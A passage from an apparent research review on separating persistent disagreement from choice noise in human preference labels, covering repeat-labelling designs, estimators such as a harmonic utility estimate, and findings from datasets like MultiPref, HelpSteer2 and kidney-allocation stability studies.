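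$$\tau = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y_1,Y_2)\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y_2,Y_3)}{\mathrm{Cov}(Y_1,Y_3)}.$$

In MIXED, a fifth of people change between waves. The three covariances are 0.30, 0.30 and 0.24, and the formula gives 0.375. If people waver without changing their underlying preferences, all three covariances are equal.

The formula fails badly if people copy their earlier answers. When everyone in NOISE copies their previous answer a fifth of the time, the covariances are 0.192, 0.192 and 0.038, and the formula gives 0.96. This is the value for SPLIT, and it is what the formula would give if everyone had a firm preference and 80% of people replaced theirs between waves. A study with a third wave therefore still needs to hide earlier answers and wait long enough between waves.

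The delay between repeats should also match how long the developer will rely on the results. A developer who plans to use a personal reward model for a year needs some repeats months apart.

Finer rating scales produce more apparent changes when annotators relabel items after a delay. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), one annotator relabelled 232 images of mountain visibility after three months and changed 54% of the exact labels. Of the 161 images that received a visibility rating both times, 89% stayed in the same broad group, good or poor. These were judgments of images rather than preferences, but the same problem arises in a preference study that offers both "slightly better" and "much better". Researchers should decide in advance whether moving between those two answers counts as a change.

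A "no preference" button reduces another source of noise, the random choices people make when they have no preference but must pick one. Scoring it as 0, with coffee as +1 and tea as −1, keeps the covariance equal to $\tau$ under Saravanan and colleagues' model, and the estimate becomes more precise. However, people may press the button to avoid reading. Giving a random group the form without the button would show whether the button changes the balance between coffee and tea.

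### How many repeats for which purpose

| Purpose | Labels from each person on the same pair |
|---|---|
| Measure the preference split | 1 |
| Measure persistent disagreement | 2 |
| Separate changes of mind from noise | 3, on different dates |
| Begin to tell two camps from a bell curve | 4 |
| Check one annotator's diligence | 2, on about 100 pairs |
| Rank responses by average utility | more as the responses get closer in value |

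The 100 pairs in the fifth row give a standard error of about 0.06 for $\eta$ if the annotator is careful 80% of the time and careful answers never vary. Liu and colleagues calculate that, even with an ideal test, checking an annotator against an expert would take 100 to 500 labels on three of the four datasets they examined.

For the last row, Aiyer and Shao derive how the number of repeats depends on $\Delta$, the smallest difference in average utility between any two options in the ranking. They rank language models over many combinations of user and task, but the drinks example shows the same problem. Suppose 34% of people value coffee 1 unit above tea and the other 66% value it 0.5 units below. Coffee's average utility is then higher by $\Delta$ = 0.34 − 0.33 = 0.01. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and people choose by the Bradley–Terry formula with probability $\sigma(\beta \times \text{gap})$,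 where $\beta$ sets how closely choices follow utilities. With $\beta = 1$ and one label per person, coffee gets 49.8% of the labels, so collapse picks tea.

Asking everyone several times, fitting each person's utility gap to their answers and averaging the gaps still gives a biased average, because the fit limits each estimate to the possible range of −1 to 1. Someone whose true gap is 1 is about as likely to choose coffee too often by chance as too rarely, but the limit removes the overestimates and keeps the underestimates. The table shows the results for ten labels per person and an unlimited number of people.

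| | True gap | Capped fit, average | Harmonic estimate, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% of people | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| 66% of people | −0.50 | −0.43 | −0.50 |
| Everyone | 0.010 | −0.033 | 0.008 |

The capped fit still ranks tea first, and adding people only makes the wrong answer more certain. Its bias comes from the random scatter in each person's share of coffee choices, which shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ repeats. Getting the bias below $\Delta$ therefore takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ repeats, or more than 900 per person in this example. In Aiyer and Shao's simulations of a nearly identical population, 768 repeats were too few and 1,024 were enough. When they reduced $\Delta$ to 0.002, the simple average needed 24,576 repeats.

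### Why a few repeats can be enough

The harmonic estimate in the last column avoids the cap. For a person who chose coffee $W$ times out of $d$, it is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\big(H_W - H_{d-W}\big), \qquad H_k = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1k,\quad H_0 = 0.$$

Someone who chose coffee 8 times out of 10 gets 1.22, and someone who chose it every time gets 2.93 instead of the infinite value that an uncapped Bradley–Terry fit would give. These individual figures are rough, but their average is nearly right. If $p$ is the person's choice probability, the true utility gap is an infinite series,

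$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{p^k-(1-p)^k}{k},$$

and the average of the harmonic estimate is exactly the first $d$ terms. The missing terms shrink exponentially as $d$ grows, so the required number of repeats is proportional to $\log(1/\Delta)$. At $\Delta = 0.002$ in the simulations, 12 repeats were enough. (The second label on its own does nothing for this ranking. Since $p^2-(1-p)^2$ equals $2p-1$, it only multiplies the one-label margin by 1.5.)

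No method can do fundamentally better. In Aiyer and Shao's pairs of populations with identical data and opposite rankings, the gap in average utility can be at least

$$\frac{2}{\beta k}\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\beta}{4}\right)^{k},$$

where $k$ is the first odd number above $d$. With $\beta = 1$, this is about 0.01 for two labels per person and 0.0004 for four. With $\beta = 5$, it is 0.08 for two labels and still 0.006 for ten. More decisive people therefore need more repeats.

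A randomized scheme reduces the average number of repeats further. It relies on $p^k$ being the probability of choosing coffee $k$ times in a row. For each person, the researcher draws a random stopping point and checks after each answer whether the person has chosen the same drink every time so far. Many people stop after one or two answers, so the researcher gives extra weight to the answers of those who continue to compensate. Aiyer and Shao prove that the average number of answers stays constant as $\Delta$ shrinks. In their simulations, the average was between 1 and 2.24, and the maximum was 12.

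The constant depends heavily on $\beta$, though. In the version without a maximum, the average has to exceed $1+e^\beta$, which is 3.7 at $\beta=1$ and 149 at $\beta=5$. Random stopping also makes the estimate more variable. In simulations with a gap of 0.005, a maximum of 32 answers and a million combinations of user and task, the randomized scheme produced the correct ranking 64% of the time. The harmonic estimate, which used all 32 answers from everyone, did so almost 100% of the time, and the simple average did so in none of the simulations.

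Most of the cost comes from the number of user and task combinations, which still has to grow roughly as $1/\Delta^2$. A small gap therefore requires a great many people even when each answers only a few times. The methods also assume that $\beta$ is known and the same for everyone, which Hess and Train's work on scale makes doubtful.

Repeats may often be unnecessary to get the order right. When Aiyer and Shao built a population from Chatbot Arena votes, one comparison per context was enough until they shifted the mix of prompts most of the way towards a deliberately difficult one. But they fitted utilities to clusters of prompts, which had already averaged out disagreement between voters within each cluster.

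### Substitutes for exact repeats

Asking the same question twice is tedious for annotators. One alternative is to have each person label many different pairs and fit a hierarchical model, which estimates individual tastes and their spread across people together. For person $i$, pair $j$ and occasion $t$, the felt difference might be

$$D_{ijt} = d_j + \theta_i x_j + c_{ij} + e_{ijt}.$$

Here $x_j$ is a feature of the pair, such as the difference in length, and $\theta_i$ is the person's lasting taste for it. The term $c_{ij}$ is the person's lasting taste for one response in this pair that the features don't capture, and $e_{ijt}$ is choice noise. If a person prefers the shorter response on many pairs, the model can estimate $\theta_i$. But without exact repeats, the model counts $c_{ij}$ as noise, as Shirali and colleagues' method does. Suppose half of all variance lies between people,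 and half of that between-person variance is specific to the pair. The model will then estimate the between-person share as a quarter.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) applies variance components of this kind to judgments about whether one sentence follows from another, and finds lasting differences in how strictly annotators judge other people's labels. When annotators choose between two responses, general strictness cancels out because it applies equally to both, so the model needs to include features that annotators may value differently.

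Other methods replace the features with a limit on the number of types of people. *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2015) assumes a fixed number of types, each with its own Bradley–Terry scores. The method tallies each user's net wins for every item, groups users with similar tallies and fits one set of scores to each group. It recovers almost everyone's preferences if each type supplies enough comparisons, but it counts any lasting difference within a type as noise. *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data* (Liang, 2016) looks for the smallest number of preferences that leaves few choices unexplained. Which choices count as errors therefore depends on the assumption that people hold only a few distinct preferences.

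Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, assume that the utilities of all the options follow a joint normal distribution. They prove that choices of the best of three options can determine how the utilities are correlated, while pairwise choices can't. Take coffee, decaf and tea, with equal average utilities and equal variances. Every pair splits 50–50 whatever the correlations are. If all three utilities are independent, each drink is the favourite of a third of people. If coffee and decaf instead have a correlation of 0.9 and tea stays independent, the utilities of coffee and decaf tend to rise and fall together, so tea is the favourite of 45% of people and the other two share the rest.

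The variation behind this correlation could be between people or within each person over time. Some people may always want something that tastes of coffee, or everyone may want it on some days and not on others. Both give the same 45%, so three-way choices by anonymous annotators can't separate persistent disagreement from choice noise.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, make stronger assumptions about the noise, which let them learn more from the data. In their model, each type of person values responses according to known features and chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula. As Halpern and colleagues explain, one comparison per annotator can't identify the mix of types in such a model, but two can under mild conditions. A ranking of three responses also provides linked comparisons from one person. Because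 the formula fixes how noise behaves, any further pattern in the linked choices is attributed to differences between types, even if it came from a passing mood that made someone value both coffee and decaf more.

Halpern and colleagues also mention response times, citing two 2026 papers, *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* and *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. The idea is that people decide faster when their preference is stronger. In the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists often use for quick decisions, evidence builds up with random fluctuations until it reaches a threshold, and it gets there sooner when the preference is stronger. If everyone has the same threshold, decisions in MIXED take about 15% less time on average than in NOISE, although both split 60–40. With a known threshold and accurate decision times,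 one label per person would be enough to work out how preference strength varies across the population.

Those conditions are hard to meet. Lowering everyone's threshold by 8% would also cut the average time by 15%, so a developer who looked only at averages could mistake a slightly hastier NOISE population for MIXED. For long responses, annotators spend most of the recorded time reading. Response times seem more useful as an addition to repeats than as a replacement.

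### A workable design

A developer who wants to estimate persistent disagreement on each of 50 pairs could have 500 people complete two waves two weeks apart, with each person labeling the same assigned set of 40 pairs in both waves. Every pair would then have 500 × 40 / 50 = 400 people who label it twice. Each session would also include ten filler pairs that the person sees only once, bringing the session to 50 comparisons and the study to 50,000 labels. Recruiting about 650 people would allow for dropouts. The developer should compare the first-wave answers of those who leave and those who stay, because losing the least careful people would make the estimate too high.

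The software randomizes the order of pairs and the position of responses in each wave, hides earlier answers and offers a "no preference" button. Pay doesn't depend on consistency. A random 200 of the 500 return for a third wave two weeks later, which adds 10,000 labels and lets researchers check for changes of mind across all the pairs together.

For each pair, the estimate is the sample covariance between the first two waves, using each wave's own average and dividing by $n-1$. With $n$ people and a forced choice, its standard error is approximately

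$$\sqrt{\frac{(1-\mu^2)^2 + 4\mu^2\tau - \tau^2}{n}}.$$

For 400 people and a 60–40 split, this is 0.048 in NOISE, 0.046 in MIXED and 0.020 in SPLIT. These figures are upper limits when people can say they have no preference. The estimate for MIXED would normally fall between about 0.28 and 0.47, well above a threshold of 0.15. The design would not reliably distinguish NOISE from the Thurstone population in which a tenth of the variance is between people, where $\tau$ is 0.06.

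If answers on different pairs are roughly independent, pooling all 50 pairs would also let the study detect a position habit that determined about one choice in eight.

A developer who wants one average for a whole dataset should spread the same number of labels over more pairs. Suppose $\tau$ varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 0.2. With 50 pairs, the estimate of the dataset's average then has a standard error of about 0.03, almost all of it from the choice of pairs. Using 500 pairs with 40 people on each takes the same number of labels and lowers the standard error to about 0.011. But the standard error for any single pair rises to 0.15, so this design can't show which pairs need personalization.

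## What repeated and multiply labelled data have shown

Developers already pay to check preference labels, but they usually compare annotators with each other or with an answer key. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected preferences between long research reports on over 5,000 queries. At least three experts judged each pair, and the majority vote became the label. If there was still no majority after a fourth expert judged the pair, the team discarded it.

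In each batch, 5% of the pairs were ones for which the researchers had already settled the right answer. These pairs came from a practice set that every expert had labelled during training, so the new labels were in a sense repeat labels by the same person. But the experts had gone over the practice set with a supervisor before seeing the pairs again, so their second answers mostly reflect whether they had learned the answer key. If the team had repeated ordinary pairs instead, 5% of some 15,000 labels would have given 750 repeats, enough to estimate the average $\tau$, the measure of persistent disagreement, with a standard error of about 0.04 for these 16 experts.

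### Earlier attempts to measure consistency

Intra-annotator agreement is the rate at which one person's repeated labels for the same item match. In 2021 Gordon and colleagues introduced the "disagreement deconvolution", which estimates each annotator's consistency to separate stable opinions from noise before scoring a classifier. In *Consistency is Key* (2023), Abercrombie, Rieser and Hovy proposed using intra-annotator agreement to separate the sources of label variation.

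Repeats take up annotators' time, so *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) suggested checking ordinary pairwise labels for cycles, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A cycle shows that the person was inconsistent, provided they used the same criterion throughout. The test is weak because only two of the eight possible outcomes of three comparisons are cycles, so a person who flips coins passes 75% of the time. Someone who follows a fixed ranking with probability 0.85 on each pair would contradict themselves on 25.5% of exact repeats but produce a cycle in only 13% of triples.

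Another shortcut is to check how definite people's answers are. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023) let annotators tick more than one label when judging whether one sentence follows from another. In 83% of responses they ticked only one. The paper infers that much of the variation came from differences between individuals rather than uncertainty within each of them. This assumes that a person who gives a definite answer today would give the same one next week.

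### Chatbot users asked again after three days

One study of chatbot responses has tested that assumption directly, on a very small scale. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to queries from their own ChatGPT histories. The model had written one answer with access to facts about the person and the other without. Three days later, ten of the people judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

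| First answer | Chose the same side again | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60% to 84% |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41% to 74% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57% to 77% |

The intervals, which are not in the paper, treat the 75 judgments as independent, although they came from ten people, some of whom are presumably steadier than others. If a tenth of the variation in agreement lay between people, the interval for the overall rate would widen to about 54% to 80%. The gap between strong and slight preferences is 15 points, with an interval from −7 to 37, so the sample can't establish that strong preferences are steadier, though that is plausible. Even so, people failed to repeat about a quarter of their "much better" answers, which suggests that confidence may be a poor guide to stability.

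The remaining 32% include both reversals and moves to the form's "about the same" option, which the researchers also counted as changes. Having that option lowers the repeat rate expected by chance. In the main study, 18% of answers were ties, so someone who answered at random with the same share of ties would repeat a side 41% of the time, not 50%.

The team dropped the slight preferences from its training and test data because of their low consistency. The team also remarks that its reward model, which predicts 72.8% of strong preferences correctly, approaches the 73.9% rate at which people agree with themselves. This comparison understates how much the model could improve. A person who picks their favoured response with probability $s$ gives two matching answers with probability $s^2 + (1-s)^2$, but a predictor that always picks the favourite is right with probability $s$, which is higher.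 Leaving ties aside, if $s$ is the same for every judgment, 73.9% agreement implies $s = 0.85$, so a perfect predictor would be right 85% of the time. The limit is 74% only if about half of the judgments are completely firm and the rest are coin flips.

These repeats can't yield $\tau$, however many there are. Each person judged answers to their own queries, so no pair had a second judge and no pair has a preference split. Someone who repeats a choice 68% of the time might be alone in that preference or share it with everybody. (The near-repeats that Ghafouri and colleagues found in PRISM and PluriHarms are more numerous, but they compare ratings, often of different texts.)

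### Sorting disagreements by their apparent cause

Zhang and colleagues studied MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people judged each pair and nobody judged the same pair twice. They counted the disagreements and classified their apparent causes, allowing more than one cause per pair. They developed ten categories while reading 100 disputed pairs from each dataset. Three of the researchers then classified 50 more pairs from each to check whether they agreed with one another.

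| Apparent cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, mainly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on grounds of safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
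| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors or broken output | 14% | 24% |

In one of their examples, the prompt is a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response is a 356-word list of things to consider, and the other is a 53-word answer that it depends on the person.

The classifiers agreed with each other only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of just under 0.6. (Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.) The samples were also small. In 50 pairs, a frequency of 24% has a 95% interval from 14% to 37%. The team classified only disputed pairs, so the table can't show whether differences in length are more common where people disagree. Most pairs of responses differ in length, and a reader looking for a reason for a disagreement will often be able to cite length.

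The cause of a disagreement doesn't determine whether it will last. Length is a matter of taste, but an annotator with no settled view about it might pick the longer answer today and the shorter one tomorrow, so style can produce choice noise. Mistakes in a response can produce persistent disagreement, because an annotator who doesn't know the subject will overlook the same error every time.

In a later position paper, *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank read more into the taxonomy than this, citing it as showing that diverging preferences are systematic and not random. They argue that developers should preserve disagreement as a value in itself, and they recommend publishing each annotator's labels. In an appendix, they concede that reliably separating real variation from annotators' mistakes remains difficult, even with the help of written explanations.

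### Reward models on disputed pairs

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether a reward model can learn which pairs divide people. They trained Bradley–Terry models based on Llama-3-8B, either on the majority vote for each pair or on every annotator's label separately. They measured a model's confidence as the probability it assigned to its higher-scored response winning. They then compared confidence on held-out pairs where nobody had rejected the majority's choice with confidence on disputed ones.

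| Dataset and training labels | Confidence, undisputed pairs | Confidence, disputed pairs | Success at spotting disputed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, majority vote | 79% | 80% | 0.46 |
| MultiPref, all labels | 67% | 66% | 0.44 |
| HelpSteer2, majority vote | 75% | 72% | 0.48 |
| HelpSteer2, all labels | 72% | 68% | 0.49 |

The last column gives the chance that the model ranks a random disputed pair as more divisive than a random undisputed one, where a smaller score gap counts as more divisive. Guessing would score 0.5. Training on all the labels made the models less confident by about the same amount on disputed and undisputed pairs. A Bradley–Terry model with enough data on each pair would reproduce every split, so these results concern what a model can infer about new text from a few labels per pair.

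The team then let the reward vary, using a model that predicts its mean and standard deviation for each response. The model treats the reward gap between two responses as normally distributed. A gap within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong one. The team trained the model to reproduce the mix of labels that each pair received. It scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2 at identifying disputed pairs, and predicted individual labels as accurately as before. A second model, which predicts how ratings spread over a five-point scale, scored 0.65 on HelpSteer2 but was slightly less accurate.

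Like the dispersion in Thurstone's Case II, the predicted standard deviation reflects both disagreement between people and noise in each person's choices. A developer could reasonably use such a model to choose which pairs to repeat, but personalizing every pair it flags would be a mistake.

### The same people in two formats

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 postgraduate students label 720 response pairs from Anthropic's HH data, with the same two students labelling each pair in two formats. In one format, the students rated each response separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both responses and chose A, B or neither. They did the two tasks at different times, with the items reshuffled.

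Converting the ratings into preferences makes the two formats comparable. The first row of figures counts only exact matches among A, B and neither.

| | Two people, ratings | Two people, choices | One person, ratings against choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 54% | 59% | 60% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

On the first measure, students agreed with themselves hardly more than with each other. But the comparison is uneven because the change of format lowers only students' agreement with themselves. Comparing one student's ratings with another student's choices would be fairer. If weighted kappa behaves like a correlation, the kappa for that comparison can't be much above 0.39, the geometric mean of the table's 0.38 and 0.40. The kappa between a student's own ratings and choices is 0.50, which leaves at least 0.11 for lasting individual taste that appears in both formats.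 About half of the variation is then choice noise or an effect of the format. The data can't separate the two, because a person who reliably likes a response less beside a rival than on its own would also look inconsistent.

Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that few pairs are inherently ambiguous. They called a pair ambiguous if the two students' scores differed by at least three points, and only a quarter of the pairs that were ambiguous in one format were also ambiguous in the other. Some of this difference between formats must be due to chance, because only two students scored each pair. Two people drawn from an evenly divided population will agree half the time, so a pair that is equally divisive in both formats will often appear ambiguous in only one.

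They tried replacing the students with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, and counted the response each model gave the higher probability as its preference. Most pairs of models agreed closely, with kappas above 0.8, twice the figure for students. But the response pairs that divided the models were almost never the ones that divided the students, with an overlap below 7%. At least for models of that size, a developer can't use disagreement among models to find the prompts that divide people.

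### Why rates from different datasets cannot be subtracted

$\tau$ is twice the gap between the rate of disagreement among people and the rate of disagreement within a person, and taking these rates from different datasets can give impossible values. *DMoERM* (2024), a paper on reward modelling, puts the usual consistency of human preference data at 60–75%, citing datasets from 2019 to 2023. If that means agreement between annotators, people disagree with each other on 25–40% of pairs. The returning chatbot users failed to repeat their choice on 32%. Together, these rates put $\tau$ between −0.14 and 0.16, but $\tau$ is a variance and can't be negative.

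The calculation fails because the two rates were measured on different pairs. People agree with each other, and with themselves, far more often on easy comparisons than on close ones. The forms also differ in how they handle ties. The order of the questions also affects agreement. In *DMoERM*, annotators agreed more on their overall preference if they had first scored qualities such as readability and logic separately.

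Separating disagreement between annotators from noise in each annotator's own choices requires measuring both with the same people and the same pairs. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, November 2026) comes close, but its eight annotators judged how similar two responses were, not which was better. Three annotators rated each of 90 pairs from 1 to 5, and each annotator saw three of their own pairs again later in the same session with the order reversed. Of the 24 repeated ratings of overall similarity, 16 were identical and eight moved by one point. By contrast, two different annotators were two or more points apart 22% of the time.

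When answers are on a scale, squared differences can replace disagreement rates. The average squared difference between one person's ratings of the same pair is 8/24 = 0.33. Between different people's ratings it is at least 0.22 × 4 = 0.88, so at least 62% of the variation in ratings of the same pair comes from lasting differences between people. With so few repeats, the true figure could be nearer 40%. Annotators may also have remembered their first rating, since there were as few as 12 items in between. Some of the lasting difference may come only from certain people giving higher numbers, which would cancel out in a choice between two responses.

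### Kidney patients: both measures on the same pairs

Unlike the studies above, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports exact repeats of a preference on pairs that several people judged. In it, 82 people chose which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. Over two weeks, each person attended up to ten sessions of 60 comparisons. Six comparisons came up twice in every session, so a person could answer each of them up to 20 times. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and shuffled their features to make the repeats harder to notice.

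Three of the six pairs were chosen to be controversial. In the first, patient A would gain 25 years of life and has two elderly dependents. Patient B would gain 20 years and has one, but has waited two years longer and would be able to work more hours. Respondents chose patient A in 63.2% of answers. On average, people gave their own more frequent answer 85.8% of the time, with a standard deviation of 14.1 points between people.

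These figures are enough to work out $\tau$. If a person gives their more frequent answer a share $s$ of the time, the square of their average label is $m^2 = (2s-1)^2$. Averaging over people gives

$$\mathbb{E}[m^2] = (2 \times 0.858 - 1)^2 + 4 \times 0.141^2 = 0.513 + 0.080 = 0.592.$$

With a limited number of answers, people look a little more consistent than they are, because chance alone pushes $s$ above one half. For 20 answers, the corrected value is $(0.592 - 0.05)/0.95 = 0.571$. The split gives $\mu = 0.632 - 0.368 = 0.264$, so $\tau = 0.571 - 0.070 = 0.50$. The same steps give the rest of the table.

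| Controversial pair | Split | Own more frequent answer | Two people agree | A person's two answers agree | $\tau$ | Largest possible $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 63–37 | 85.8% | 54% | 79% | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Second | 53–47 | 86.4% | 50% | 80% | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Third | 72–28 | 87.9% | 60% | 82% | 0.45 | 0.81 |

With a sample of 82 people, each $\tau$ has a standard error of about 0.05 or 0.06. Not everyone attended every session, and if people had averaged ten answers instead of 20, the estimates would be about 0.02 lower. All three estimates are well above the MIXED population's 0.375. In Thurstone's model, about 80% of the variance for the second pair would have to lie between people.

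So most of the disagreement on these pairs is persistent, but a good deal of noise remains. If supporters of both patients were equally steady, about 68% of people would lean towards patient A in the first pair, although only 63% of answers favoured A. A single past answer would identify a person's lean about 86% of the time. (A hospital can't run a separate waiting list for each member of the public, so here a high $\tau$ is no argument for personalization.)

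On the three uncontroversial pairs, the less popular patient received 0.8%, 0.3% and 0.5% of the answers, and people departed from their own usual choice 1.0%, 0.4% and 0.6% of the time. One person among the 82 who always chose the less popular patient would have contributed about 1.2% of the answers without ever departing from their usual choice. Almost all the minority answers must therefore have come from people who normally sided with the majority, as in NOISE. The same people, in the same sessions, disagreed persistently on other pairs.

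The easy pairs also suggest that carelessness explains little of the inconsistency on the controversial pairs. If people slipped equally often on every question, slips would account for at most one of the 12 to 14 points. When a window asked people to confirm each choice, they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. Inconsistency rose with how long people took and how hard they found the decision, which fits close calls better than inattention. However, the researchers excluded anyone who gave fewer than half of the requested answers and every session with a failed attention check, so a less selected group might be less consistent.

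*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, looked at whether people's reasons change too. Of the 1,227 people who had passed the attention checks, it analysed 404 who completed at least three sessions. Depending on the pair, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the patients' advantages were evenly balanced. We can't work out $\tau$ from this rate without knowing how many people usually chose each patient. If everyone chose patient A 80% of the time, $\tau$ would be zero. If half of them chose A 80% of the time and the other half chose B 80% of the time, $\tau$ would be 0.36, even though people would depart from their usual answer 20% of the time in both cases.

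Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's 60 answers in each session, and measured how often a person's models from two sessions predicted the same choice. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew. Independent noise would lower agreement between any two sessions by the same amount, so the decline suggests that some people were changing how they decided. Some came to rely on fewer of the patients' features as the study went on, which could be because they had thought about what matters or because they wanted to finish sooner.
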